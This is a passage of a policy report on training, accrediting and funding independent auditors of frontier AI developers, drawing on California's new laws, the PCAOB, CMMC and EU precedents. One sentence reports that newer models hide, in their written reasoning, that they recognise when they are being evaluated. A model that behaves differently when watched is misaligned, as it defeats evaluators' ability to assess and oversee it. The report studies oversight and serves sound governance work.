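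Supervisors are harder to find. MATS has about 100 mentors for about 120 fellows in each intake, and it used the scores partly to cut the pool to a size that mentors could review. So mentors' time limits both who gets considered and who gets a place. If each fellow needed five hours of a mentor's time a week, a 12-week intake of 120 would take 7,200 hours, or about four years of one person's work. That is modest for training so many people, but the hours have to come from experts who are already busy, and an organisation the size of METR, with 35 staff, can't spare many hours.

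Many MATS mentors work for the companies that need auditing. The mentors for autumn 2026 include researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, according to MATS. Fellows learn a lot from these mentors, who know frontier models well. A fellow who later audits one of those companies may have to judge a former mentor's work or still depend on that mentor for a reference.

Classroom teaching is easier to expand than supervision, because an extra lecturer can help dozens of people at once, while a supervisor who checks each trainee's test designs and conclusions can look after only a few. ARENA taught its May intake with a head teaching assistant and a rotating group of three others. Around ten of the 26 participants criticised the morning lectures, most often because they were rushed, so there is some room to improve the teaching before enlarging the classes.

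Limited access to models constrains the later stages of training. Anyone can practise on a released model, and trainees can learn elicitation by fine-tuning models whose parameters are free to download. They can't learn to examine an unreleased model or a developer's internal records without the developer's permission, which few outside organisations have. Kalkar and colleagues report that developers have restricted what even these organisations may see and given them very little time. A team with only a few days to test a model has little time to teach newcomers.

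Developers could help training programmes by giving them access to older internal models, including versions without guardrails, along with sample risk assessments and release records. This material would be less sensitive than the equivalent for a current model. Trainees could use it to practise the whole job. Instructors who knew what had later gone wrong with a model could check whether the trainees had found those problems.

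Computing budgets are usually big enough to learn on. MATS gave each summer fellow $12,000 for computing, and in the autumn it raised this to $8,000 a month, or about $18,000 over ten weeks. The summer budget would have paid for slightly more than one full run of PaperBench, the costly research test described earlier. Professional investigations can need far more. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse the Hugging Face break-in, 33 times a summer fellow's budget. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, some millions of tokens (short pieces of text) long. METR also had to keep asking OpenAI to raise its usage limit, from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. Few trainees will get to practise on that scale, so most will have to learn it during an actual investigation.

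### Academics as part-time auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme that would give graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and professors supplementary training, then pay them for part-time audit work. The basic level would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and people could add endorsements in subjects such as capability evaluation, cybersecurity or biosecurity. Those without accreditation could still join an audit in a limited role, such as technical analysis, and learn from the rest of the team.

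Employing academics and students part-time on audits has several advantages. Many academics already have the technical skills, and students could use the money and experience. An audit team may need a virologist for only two weeks a year. Part-time academics could also help when several audits fall due together. Brundage and colleagues think it may be difficult to build a large enough pool of disinterested auditors quickly without such measures.

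Part-time recruits each add only a little capacity. If 100 academics each gave four weeks a year, they would supply 400 person-weeks, enough to cover three developers at the 120 person-weeks per developer in the earlier illustrative headcount. Training each of them for five weeks would take 500 person-weeks, more than they would work in the first year. The training would therefore be worthwhile only if they came back for several years. Professors are likely to stay in the pool longer than doctoral students but have fewer free weeks.

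Secrecy makes audit work less attractive to young researchers, who need to publish. A student working under terms like those for the GPT-5 tests might spend a month on an audit that could never appear in a thesis. A programme could partly solve this by letting students publish the methods they develop while keeping the company's results confidential.

Conflicts of interest are a bigger difficulty, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that their plan raises the revolving-door problem. A doctoral student in machine learning may hope to work for the company under audit. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) imagines an evaluator who, halfway through an evaluation, is offered a job by the company at four times his salary. The evaluator also worries that he would lose future invitations if his report were critical. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1, the testing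 organisations' standard on independence, would miss some conflicts of this kind because its employment check does not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending offers. Academics who move between universities and industry could easily have all three.

Research funding can create further ties. Arena's *Academic Partnerships Program First Cohort* names seven academics, including researchers at Stanford and the University of Chicago, whose work on AI evaluation the company supported in spring 2026. Arena, which has no connection with the ARENA bootcamp, compares AI models and does not build frontier models. An audit team would need to know about such grants as well as its members' past employers, though Arena's support doesn't show that any of the seven is biased.

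Other professions use cooling-off periods, during which an auditor can't join a company they have audited. A year's ban would be a lot to ask of a student in return for a few weeks of paid work. Limiting the ban to the audited company would help, but there are so few frontier developers that a student who helped audit three of them would still be barred from much of the job market. The students with the best prospects in industry, who are often the most skilled, would have the strongest reason to turn down audit work.

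As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees of AI companies do narrowly defined technical work under a lead auditor who has no such conflict of interest. This arrangement would also suit students. A student could, for example, build the scaffold and run the tests, while the lead auditor decided what the results meant. Lead auditors would hold no shares directly in the company being audited, and everyone else on the team would disclose theirs. Public registers could list these interests.

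Brundage and colleagues recognize that a lead auditor could end up lending their name to work done entirely by a subcontractor. They suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing. A signature helps only if the lead auditor understands the work well enough to challenge it. Part-time academics would therefore need experienced evaluators to supervise them, which would at first add to the demand for such evaluators.

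## Approving auditors and holding them to account

A lead auditor's signature means little unless someone checks that auditors are competent and can bar bad ones from signing again. Britain has begun to build a profession that might do this, and California has passed two laws on approving auditors. Researchers have proposed stronger oversight bodies, modelled on the one that oversees American accountants. All these plans need people who can judge a frontier audit, but there are few of them, and many have ties to AI companies.

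### The chain of approval

In most industries, approval passes down a chain that starts with a national accreditation body, which in Britain is UKAS. For ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditors, UKAS assesses PECB, and PECB checks each candidate's experience and exam result. A certified auditor might then work for BSI, which UKAS has separately accredited to certify companies. BSI sends a team to a company and certifies its management system if it meets the standard.

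BSI can withdraw the company's certificate if it finds serious faults on a later visit, PECB can cancel the auditor's certificate, and UKAS can withdraw accreditation from either firm. UKAS assessors review paperwork and also sit in on some of the certifiers' audits. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, clients can use a UKAS service called CertCheck to find accredited certifiers.

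Withdrawing an auditor's approval is a penalty only if someone requires auditors to have it. A doctor who is struck off can't practise, because the law reserves the job for registered doctors. But an auditor who lost a PECB certificate could still sell AI audits to any client who didn't check.

The chain also doesn't yet reach the people who test frontier models. To be accredited, a testing laboratory has to show that its methods measure what it says they measure. A chemist can do this with a sample of known composition, but an AI evaluator rarely has a model whose full abilities are already known. Kalkar and colleagues conclude that the criteria and institutions for certifying AI evaluators don't exist yet. Under their proposal, an accredited certifier would test evaluators. An independent verification organisation (IVO) could not certify its own staff and would keep its official status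 only while they held current certificates.

### Britain's plan to build a profession first

In September 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology compared three kinds of scheme that the government could back to improve the quality of AI assurance. For a bias audit, for example, a scheme could approve the auditor, the audit method, or the firm that sells the audit. The department chose to start with schemes that approve people.

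The department thought the market was too immature for certifying methods or accrediting firms. Certifying a method can be slow and expensive. The department cited a 2021 survey about the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, in which approval took six months to a year on average. Many firms had opted out because of the cost. Certification might also suggest that experts agree on a method when they don't, and a firm would find it harder to change the method later. Accrediting firms was difficult because there were few standards to assess them against.

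This reasoning is sensible but doesn't entirely favour certifying people, because examiners also need some agreement about what a good audit is. If there isn't enough agreement to certify a method, there may not be enough to write a demanding exam. Registration is easier to start, since assessors can judge a candidate's past work. The department pointed to the UK Cyber Security Council, which has a common standard of competence for its profession and recognises specialisms within it. The department also thought it might be premature to set up a regulated professional body immediately.

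In June 2026 the government launched a consortium led by BCS, the professional institute for IT. Its other members include UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute. At the launch, techUK, which leads the consortium's industry advisory group, said the field still had no professional body to set and uphold standards. The consortium has until about June 2027 to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and to map what information auditors need from their clients. A certificate or register would come after that.

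A voluntary code gives nobody the power to discipline an auditor. It could still be useful if large clients refused to hire people who hadn't signed it, or if a later register made it a condition of membership. The consortium will have to manage conflicts of interest, because BCS and BSI already sell AI qualifications and could profit from the profession they are designing.

### California's two laws

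On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which creates an official status for IVOs, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. The state's Government Operations Agency will run both schemes. The table draws on the enacted texts in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs approval | Auditors that want the title of IVO | Anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" |
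| Date | Agency must publish its criteria by 1 January 2028 | Register must open by 1 January 2029, when the ban on unregistered auditors begins |
| Competence | Agency must consider whether the applicant has staff with enough technical expertise | No entry test, but each audit team must have the skills for the job |
| Payment by the audited company | Allowed at market rates, if it doesn't depend on the result | Reasonable pay allowed |
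| Reporting | Yearly report on methods, funding and governance to the agency and legislature | Signed report to the audited company; records kept for 10 years |
| Penalty | Suspension or loss of the title | Removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General or another enforcer; no fine set |

SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), but it gives them a modest incentive to do so. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law counts as relevant evidence, though it doesn't settle the case. The agency has a deadline for publishing its criteria but none for approving the first IVO. Its procedures for suspending IVOs must take account of conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records and cybersecurity lapses.

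Registration under AB 1405 is compulsory, but the initial requirements are light. An applicant lists any certificates it holds, describes its services in up to 500 words and submits a standard operating procedure. Nobody tests whether the applicant can audit, and the agency's website must say that registration isn't an endorsement. If someone later reports a bad audit, the agency may investigate, but it must give the auditor a chance to fix or contest the problem before removing the auditor from the register. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them.

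The law may also miss much of the most important work on frontier AI. It covers audits of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An evaluator who tests whether a model can attack a computer network probably doesn't have to register if no state law calls for the test. An earlier version of SB 813, described in an analysis by the California State Assembly, would also have covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard" and set up a state commission on AI standards and safety, but lawmakers dropped both provisions.

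Kalkar and colleagues report that, starting in 2028, Illinois will require developers to hire auditors who are "competent" and "financially independent", but the act doesn't specify who designates them. California will designate IVOs but doesn't require developers to hire them. The two laws could work well together if California designates some IVOs in time for Illinois developers to use them. Connecticut is trying a smaller pilot, in which the state can select up to five IVOs.

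### Proposals for an auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues want more training and more discipline for auditors. Their programme would accredit individuals, as well as organisations that had enough accredited staff and a quality-control system. A government could then refuse to buy an AI system unless an accredited organisation had audited the developer.

Brundage and colleagues would put a non-profit "auditor of auditors" above the programme, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the firms that audit American public companies. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body would inspect auditors' work, revoke accreditation and impose fines. It could also pay more than a government department, which would help it recruit people who can earn $500,000 elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues suggest that several governments appoint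 and remove its board members, and that many members come from outside both AI and auditing, to make it harder for one government or industry to control the body.

One way to inspect an audit is to have another auditor repeat it with the same access. This would show whether two competent teams reach the same conclusion, which nobody knows yet. It would also use scarce labour. In the illustrative headcount given earlier, repeating a tenth of the work for ten developers would take 120 person-weeks a year, or four people on top of the original 40.

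Kalkar and colleagues propose inspecting a mix of randomly chosen evaluations, high-stakes ones and those that have drawn credible complaints. An IVO whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the analysis at its own expense, and after serious or repeated faults it would get no new work while the overseer reviewed its status. Approval would cover only named kinds of work, so an IVO approved to assess AI tutors couldn't move into cyberattack tests without further checks. But the full plan also includes a fund administrator, an arbitration authority, standards setters and institutions to validate methods. Those are a lot of bodies for a field with a few dozen frontier evaluators, and much of their work would need staff with the same skills.

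The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from industry and assign an auditor to each audit. It favors private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened federal agencies. One ended courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, and another concerned the president's power to remove a member of an independent commission. Under the proposal, private experts would do the technical work with government oversight. Political pressure could still reach them through whoever controlled the clearinghouse. Paying the fee is also optional, so a developer that expected a bad audit might stay out unless customers or the law pushed it to join.

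Lawsuits are another way to hold auditors to account, but they might also deter good auditors. Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit firm is tiny compared with a frontier developer and could refuse to audit the riskiest systems for fear of being sued. They favour limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. A federal discussion draft from June 2026 would go further and make IVOs immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That would also protect careless auditors, and a victim might find that neither the developer nor the auditor was liable.

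### The accounting board's record

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Until then, auditors had largely policed themselves. The board started badly when its first chairman, William Webster, resigned within weeks over his past role at a company facing fraud allegations.

The board then moved fairly fast. In April 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission declared it ready to operate, and the board adopted the profession's existing auditing standards as interim ones. American firms that audited public companies had to register by October. Inspectors made limited visits to the four largest firms that year and published their first reports in August 2004, 25 months after the act. If Congress created an AI board in January 2027, the same pace would put its first inspection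 reports around February 2029.

An AI board would probably be slower than the PCAOB, which could adopt a complete set of existing standards and hire from a large licensed profession. Public companies had also been required to buy audits since the 1930s.

In 2004 the board issued the first major standard it had written itself, which told auditors how to examine companies' internal controls over financial reporting. Companies complained about the cost, and in 2007 the board replaced it with a simpler one. A three-year wait was tolerable in accounting, but an AI test left in the rules that long would be out of date, because several generations of models would have come and gone.

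PCAOB inspectors found that 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, and 39% in 2024, lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion. Inspectors deliberately pick many of the riskier audits, so the average audit is probably better. Still, these are poor results after two decades of supervision, and the public wouldn't know about them without inspections.

The board has also had trouble with its own staff. KPMG, one of the four largest firms, hired people from the board and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty for this and for cheating on training exams. An AI board would hire from a much smaller pool, where many inspectors and auditors would already know each other.

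### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on the company for repeat business has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee for this audit is fixed. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could switch agencies if they didn't like the rating, and risky mortgage securities received top ratings. California's ban on payment that depends on results would not have prevented this, because the banks paid whatever the rating was but could take their next job elsewhere.

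Kalkar and colleagues propose to remedy this with a compulsory fund, which developers would pay into and an administrator would use to choose and pay the evaluator. American drug companies already pay fees towards the government's review of their products, and public companies pay for the PCAOB. The cost would not be a serious obstacle. Salaries for the 40 field staff in the illustrative headcount came to between $11 million and $20 million a year. Split equally among ten developers, that is $1.1 million to $2 million each, before overheads.

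Developers could start a fund without waiting for a law. Meta put $130 million, meant to last six years, into a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against decisions to remove posts. That is about $22 million a year, slightly more than the top of the salary estimate. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta cannot take the money back, but the board still relies on Meta to add more.

Assigning auditors is harder than collecting money. If only four organisations can run a certain kind of test and two of them have recent ties to the developer, the administrator can choose only between the other two. It might also pick a worse match than the developer would have. Brundage and colleagues accept payment by the audited company for now but want progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026, before the market comes to depend on the present arrangement. Acting early seems right, since large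 audit firms with established clients would have a strong reason to oppose the change later.

Auditors can also earn money by fixing what they find. Kalkar and colleagues would ban IVOs from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. AB 1405 only stops auditors from reviewing their own work. A firm could therefore earn far more from consulting for a developer than from auditing it, as long as it didn't audit the work it had consulted on. The general rule against interests that impair independence might cover the worst cases, but the agency would have to decide which interests qualify.

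### Moving between companies and auditors

Waiting periods are meant to stop people from auditing their old colleagues or pleasing a future employer. AB 1405 deals mainly with old colleagues. It bars an audit firm from assigning anyone who worked for the audited company in the previous 12 months and had a material role in the subject of the audit. A former Anthropic safety researcher who joined an audit firm would have to wait up to a year to audit Anthropic's safety work but could audit OpenAI immediately.

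The rule on future employers is much weaker. Individuals can't seek or accept a job with the company while taking part in its audit. The 2025 version of the bill, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, banned auditors from joining the company for 12 months afterwards. The enacted version has no waiting period, so an auditor can apply to the company as soon as the audit ends. An auditor who hopes to work there has a reason to be lenient, even if they haven't told anyone.

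A reasonable argument for the weaker rule is that a year's ban could deter scarce evaluators from audit work. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods in both directions but accept that a long one may be too restrictive in such a small field. A fair compromise would be a shorter ban for junior staff and a full year for the person who signs the report, because the signatory has the most influence over the conclusion.

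Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule that evaluators recuse themselves from assessing any company in which they or a close relative directly owns shares. The rule could exclude many former employees, because they often can't sell their shares quickly while the company is private.

### Evaluators inside companies

Embedded evaluators, such as the six METR staff due to work at Anthropic under an arrangement announced in October 2026, have the best access but are in the most awkward position. Anthropic has also partnered with the consultancy Accenture to set up an evaluation practice.

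The case for embedding evaluators is strong, since they can follow a model through its internal use and question the engineer who notices something odd. But the company lets them in and can presumably ask them to leave. Kalkar and colleagues worry that if this becomes normal, evaluation will mainly serve developers' purposes and leave out the hospitals, employers and members of the public affected by the results. They also report that disputes over publishing have already put the evaluators' independence at risk. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) also questions whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight.

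In September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter, published by the AI Evaluator Forum, calling for standards for independent evaluators. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that the signatories included a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether California should require embedding and whether it should define an adequate audit.

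If the state wants evaluators embedded in AI companies, it will have to reconcile this with SB 813, which requires the agency to consider whether an independent verification organization (IVO) is free of any "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. An evaluator who works on the company's premises, with its computers and by its permission, fairly clearly depends on it. The agency could read the phrase narrowly and instead require contracts that protect the evaluator. Such a contract might guarantee the right to publish a finding after a fixed delay, and require the company to explain its reasons publicly if it ends the arrangement early.

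Rotation would help limit friendships between embedded evaluators and the developer's staff. American accounting rules require the lead partner on an audit to step down after five years, which is far too long for someone who works alongside the staff every day. But moving evaluators every six months would waste much of what they had learned about the company. Embedding also requires many people. Six evaluators at each of ten developers would come to 60, which is 50% more than the 40 who could do all the periodic evaluations and audits in the illustrative headcount.

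### Whether to set requirements now

The main objection to official standards is that they would come too early. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both California bills because national and international AI standards were still developing and a separate state regime could add to the confusion, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both bills. The Alliance has an interest in fewer rules, but Brundage and colleagues, who want much more auditing, share part of its concern. Standards usually take years to change, while AI can change in months. Once companies are judged by a test, they also have a reason to train for it.

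Evaluators' recent experience shows how a rule for auditors could become outdated. A regulator might once have sensibly told auditors to search models' written reasoning for signs that the models had recognised who was asking. Newer models no longer reveal this in their reasoning, so an auditor who followed the rule today would find nothing and could report that there was no problem.

Waiting also does harm, mostly to buyers. A hospital choosing an AI system can't tell a careful audit from a careless one, so it may well choose the cheaper. Good auditors then struggle to charge for the extra work. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said the quality of British assurance services was unclear, and cited a finding that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. Meanwhile, developers continue to choose their own evaluators. A hasty scheme could make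 this worse by giving weak audits official approval. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly built system could protect AI companies more than people.

Much of the disagreement goes away if regulators treat conduct and methods separately. Rules about who pays, who owns shares, what the auditor couldn't see and how long to keep records don't depend on the latest model, so regulators could adopt them now with little risk that they would soon be outdated. Testing methods go out of date faster. Kalkar and colleagues would begin with what an overseer can already check, such as expertise and quality control, and add requirements as researchers validate the methods. A bill in Ohio would let the state revoke an IVO's licence if its methods became obsolete, which would at least make the auditor responsible for keeping them current.

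California has mostly followed this approach. AB 1405 has detailed rules on independence and reporting, and requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards where appropriate ones exist. Its weak point is competence. Hardly any such standards exist for frontier evaluation, and a firm with no relevant experience could join the register in 2029 and advertise its registration number. The best safeguard would be a practical test, such as the hidden-ability exam described earlier, which the agency could update every year without a change in the law.

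## Audit mandates that came before there were enough auditors

Illinois and California have ordered audits before there was a profession to carry them out, as other governments did earlier. New York City required audits of hiring software, the US Defense Department of its suppliers' cybersecurity, and the European Union of medical devices and then of AI. All three postponed at least one deadline, but a shortage of trained people was rarely the first problem. Employers in New York published few audits, many American defence suppliers seem not to have been ready for inspection, and European governments were slow to approve the organisations that would do the audits.

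### Bias audits in New York City

Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers that use automated tools to screen applicants or choose whom to promote must get an independent audit for race and gender bias every year and publish it. They must also tell applicants about the tool in the job listing. The city council passed the law in 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023 after two postponements. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, New York was the first jurisdiction to mandate bias audits of commercial software.

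Auditors need no licence, certificate or experience. They only have to be impartial, with no part in building or using the tool, no job with the employer or the vendor, and no financial interest in either. The main calculation is the impact ratio described earlier. There is no pass mark, so an employer can publish a poor ratio and keep using the tool.

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports (about 5%) and 13 notices to applicants (about 3%). Employers decide for themselves whether their software falls under the law, so where the students found no report, an outsider can't tell whether the employer broke the law or has no software that it covers.

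There is little sign that employers had to wait for auditors. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every published audit they could find up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Three firms produced more than half of the reports, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. That is about 25 reports in 16 months, which is not much work for three firms, though they may have done other audits that were never published. Some auditors have argued that these audits do not fully evaluate a hiring tool.

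The state's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists badly handled complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews among the reasons. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one possible breach. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17, according to AI Audits USA. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city also did a poor job of reviewing the bias audits. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but the city has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

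The main constraint in New York was weak demand for audits. An employer that decided the law didn't apply to it saved the price of an audit and ran little risk of a fine. Any shortage of skilled people was in the city department that had to check compliance.

### Cybersecurity assessors for defence suppliers

The Defense Department buys from about 200,000 companies, many of which hold sensitive but unclassified information. Those companies had to meet 110 security requirements, but in 2019 the department's inspector general found that they did not do so consistently. *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, describes how the department responded in 2020 by creating the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which suppliers with such information would need an outside assessment every three years. The standard was clear, but there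 was no corps of CMMC assessors to apply it.

An assessor qualifies in stages:

1. A candidate trains with an approved provider and becomes a Certified Professional, who can help on an assessment but can't make the final decisions.
2. After further training and certification, the candidate becomes a Certified Assessor.
3. An assessor with five years in cybersecurity, five in management and three in auditing or assessment can become a Lead Assessor, given a suitable advanced qualification.

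Professionals and assessors also need a government background check. The Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit that accredits assessment firms, says the checks take several months and have slowed the supply of assessors. The firms must pass a government inspection against the same 110 requirements as the suppliers they assess. In December 2025, 92 firms were authorised, 14 had passed the inspection and were waiting for authorisation, and another 14 were waiting to be inspected.

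The table's figures come from GAO, The Cyber AB and three other sources. The size of the first class is from PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*, the April and July 2025 figures are from ISI's *Cyber AB Monthly Data* (2025), and the number of suppliers certified by late 2025 is from Summit 7's *Are there really too few CMMC assessors* (2026).

| Date | Certified assessors | Suppliers certified so far |
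|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | 73 expected, all provisional | None |
| April 2025 | 345 | 89 |
| July 2025 | 455 | 269 |
| Late 2025 | 633 | 575 |
| August 2026 | More than 1,100 | About 2,000 |

The number of assessors grew slowly at first, largely because the department spent years rewriting the rules. The Cyber AB complains of a three-year pause. Once the rules were final, the number of assessors rose quickly, by about 290 between April and December 2025 and by at least 470 in the next eight months.

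On 13 July 2026, the US Department of Defense's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, suspended Phase 2 of the CMMC programme, which was due to make outside assessments a condition of many contracts from 10 November. In a memo quoted in Latham & Watkins' *What Defense Contractors Should Know About DOD Suspension of CMMC Phase 2*, she blamed high costs, complicated rules and "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity". The Small Business Administration said that more than 120,000 small businesses would have had to rely on "only about 100 approved assessors". That seems to be the number of firms. There were about ten times as many individual assessors, and one firm can field several teams.

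Summit 7, which sells cybersecurity services to suppliers, disputes that there was any shortage. It assumed that only half of the certified assessors were active and that each team did two assessments a month. At that rate, assessors could have completed 433 assessments in July, but only 207 suppliers got certificates. The department forecast a peak of 16,610 assessments a year, after several years of gradual introduction. Summit 7 calculates that this would take about 3,500 assessors.

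These figures are a little optimistic because they imply about 2.5 assessors per team, and The Cyber AB says the rules require three. With teams of three, capacity in July falls to about 370 and the number needed at the peak rises to about 4,200. Summit 7 also treats a running total of 575 certificates as the number suppliers earned in the programme's first month, and says this is more than the department expected in a year. In ISI's table, 269 of them date from July 2025 or earlier. Even after these corrections, assessors had plenty of spare time in July 2026.

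Weak demand was the limiting factor. Summit 7 attributes this to suppliers not yet having met the 110 requirements. Some may instead have been ready but waiting until a contract forced them to pay for an assessment, which the department thought could cost as much as $117,768.

A shortage could still have come later. The number of assessors grew by about 7% a month between December and August, and at that rate it would have reached 3,500 around the end of 2027. If the programme had instead kept adding the same number of assessors each month, it would not have reached 3,500 until early 2030. The department should have assessed the risk of having too few assessors years ago, but GAO found in March 2026 that it had not done so, and officials planned to rely on waivers.

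By late 2026, there was no queue for compulsory third-party assessments left to measure. MeriTalk reports that contracting officers had to remove these assessments from contracts, though suppliers must still assess themselves, according to the DoD CIO's website. A task force set out short- and medium-term changes in October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

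The suspension may be causing the shortage it was supposed to relieve. Summit 7 had begun to hear of cancelled assessments and of firms laying off assessors. The Cyber AB warned that its assessors and firms would probably not survive another long break. Both organisations depend on the programme for income, but people may well be unwilling to spend months qualifying for work that the government might cancel again.

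### Inspection bodies for medical devices

In the EU, manufacturers of most medium- and high-risk medical devices need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national government has approved to inspect them. A stricter regulation entered into force in 2017, and existing bodies had to apply for approval again. The *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) by Team-NB, the bodies' trade association, lists 18 bodies approved under it in 2020, 25 in 2021, 36 in 2022 and 42 in 2023. The Austrian National Public Health Institute (2026) counted 53 in its latest survey for the EU, including any approved only for diagnostic tests such as blood tests.

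The EU delayed the start of its medical device regulation from May 2020 to May 2021 because of the pandemic. Devices certified under the old rules had until May 2024 to get new certificates. In 2023, because too few new certificates had been issued, the EU extended that deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for the rest.

Approving more bodies did not clear the backlog. By October 2025, manufacturers had submitted 33,175 applications and received 17,549 certificates, according to Chen's *EU MDR notified body capacity crisis* (2026). That left about 15,600 applications without certificates, though manufacturers will have withdrawn some of them and the bodies refused others. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates issued* gives running totals of 5,727 certificates for 2023, 11,292 for 2024 and 16,453 for 2025, so the bodies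 issued about 5,600 in 2024 and 5,200 in 2025. At the 2025 rate, they would need three years to deal with 15,600 applications, which is almost exactly the time left before the final deadline, and new applications keep arriving.

The number of bodies is a poor guide to how much work they can do. Of the 41 that answered Team-NB's survey, two had each issued more than 1,000 certificates, 33 had issued fewer than 300, and half of all those surveyed had issued 68 or fewer. The eight busiest must have issued more than 40% of the total, so losing one of them would matter much more than gaining several small ones.

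Until about 2023, the limiting step was approving organisations. After that, it was probably the time taken to review each application, which depends on staff and on how complete the manufacturer's file is. Demand may also have weakened. RAPS cites a study for the European Commission in which more than half of manufacturers had cut their product ranges to cope with the new rules.

### The EU AI Act

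The AI Act also uses notified bodies, but developers can assess most high-risk systems themselves, including hiring software. Outside assessment is mainly for some biometric systems, such as face recognition, and for AI in products that already need an inspection, such as medical devices.

By December 2026, there may still be no body approved to do this. Team-NB's *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* says that governments can't begin approving bodies until the EU and its member states have adopted further legislation, perhaps in early 2027.

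The EU has postponed its AI Act rules for high-risk systems. Most obligations for stand-alone systems were due on 2 August 2026 and now start on 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI built into other products, the date is 2 August 2028, as Danish Standards reports in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. When the European Commission proposed the delay, it blamed late approval of national authorities and assessment bodies and a lack of harmonised standards, the technical documents that turn the act's general requirements into something a company can follow and an assessor can check. A European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) briefing gives the same reasons.

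Missing standards and slow approval were both limiting steps, and training more assessors would have fixed neither.

Team-NB complains that legislators let almost two years pass without making approval possible, then added only one year for AI in products. Its members want to do this work and would benefit from quick approval, but their experience with medical devices supports the complaint. Three years after the medical device regulation entered into force, only 18 bodies had been approved. The AI proposal gave existing bodies until 2 February 2028 to apply, as Taylor Wessing explains in *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*. A body that waited until then would have six months to get approval and assess its clients' products before the August deadline.

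Frontier models come under a different part of the act, so none of these bodies will test them. Developers can show that they comply with that part by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signatories whose models could pose a systemic risk, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, agree to have qualified independent external evaluators test those models, in addition to running their own tests. To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned, experience of testing models and adequate information security, but they don't need a certificate or official approval.

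The code lets a developer go without an external evaluator in two cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer looked early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and failed to appoint one. It must then account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

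The second exception makes sense when evaluators are scarce, because the rule still applies to every developer that can find one, whereas the Defense Department suspended its rule for everyone. But a developer that would rather not be tested can offer a low fee, one week of access and a strict ban on publication, then truthfully report that no suitable evaluator accepted. The EU's AI Office could make this harder by asking to see the terms the developer offered and the replies from evaluators who declined.

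### Fewer companies and rarer skills

Frontier AI would need far fewer assessors than any of these mandates. The illustrative headcount earlier in the report was 40 field staff for ten developers. CMMC added more than ten times that number in eight months, but it could recruit from a large existing workforce in computer security and auditing, and its assessors check the same 110 requirements every time.

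If the number of frontier evaluators also grew by 7% a month, it would double every ten months and rise from 40 to 100 in about 13 months. If each newcomer needs six months of supervised work, as assumed earlier, every experienced evaluator would have to supervise one person for six months out of every ten. That might be possible, but they would complete fewer evaluations while supervising, just as the first legal deadlines arrived.

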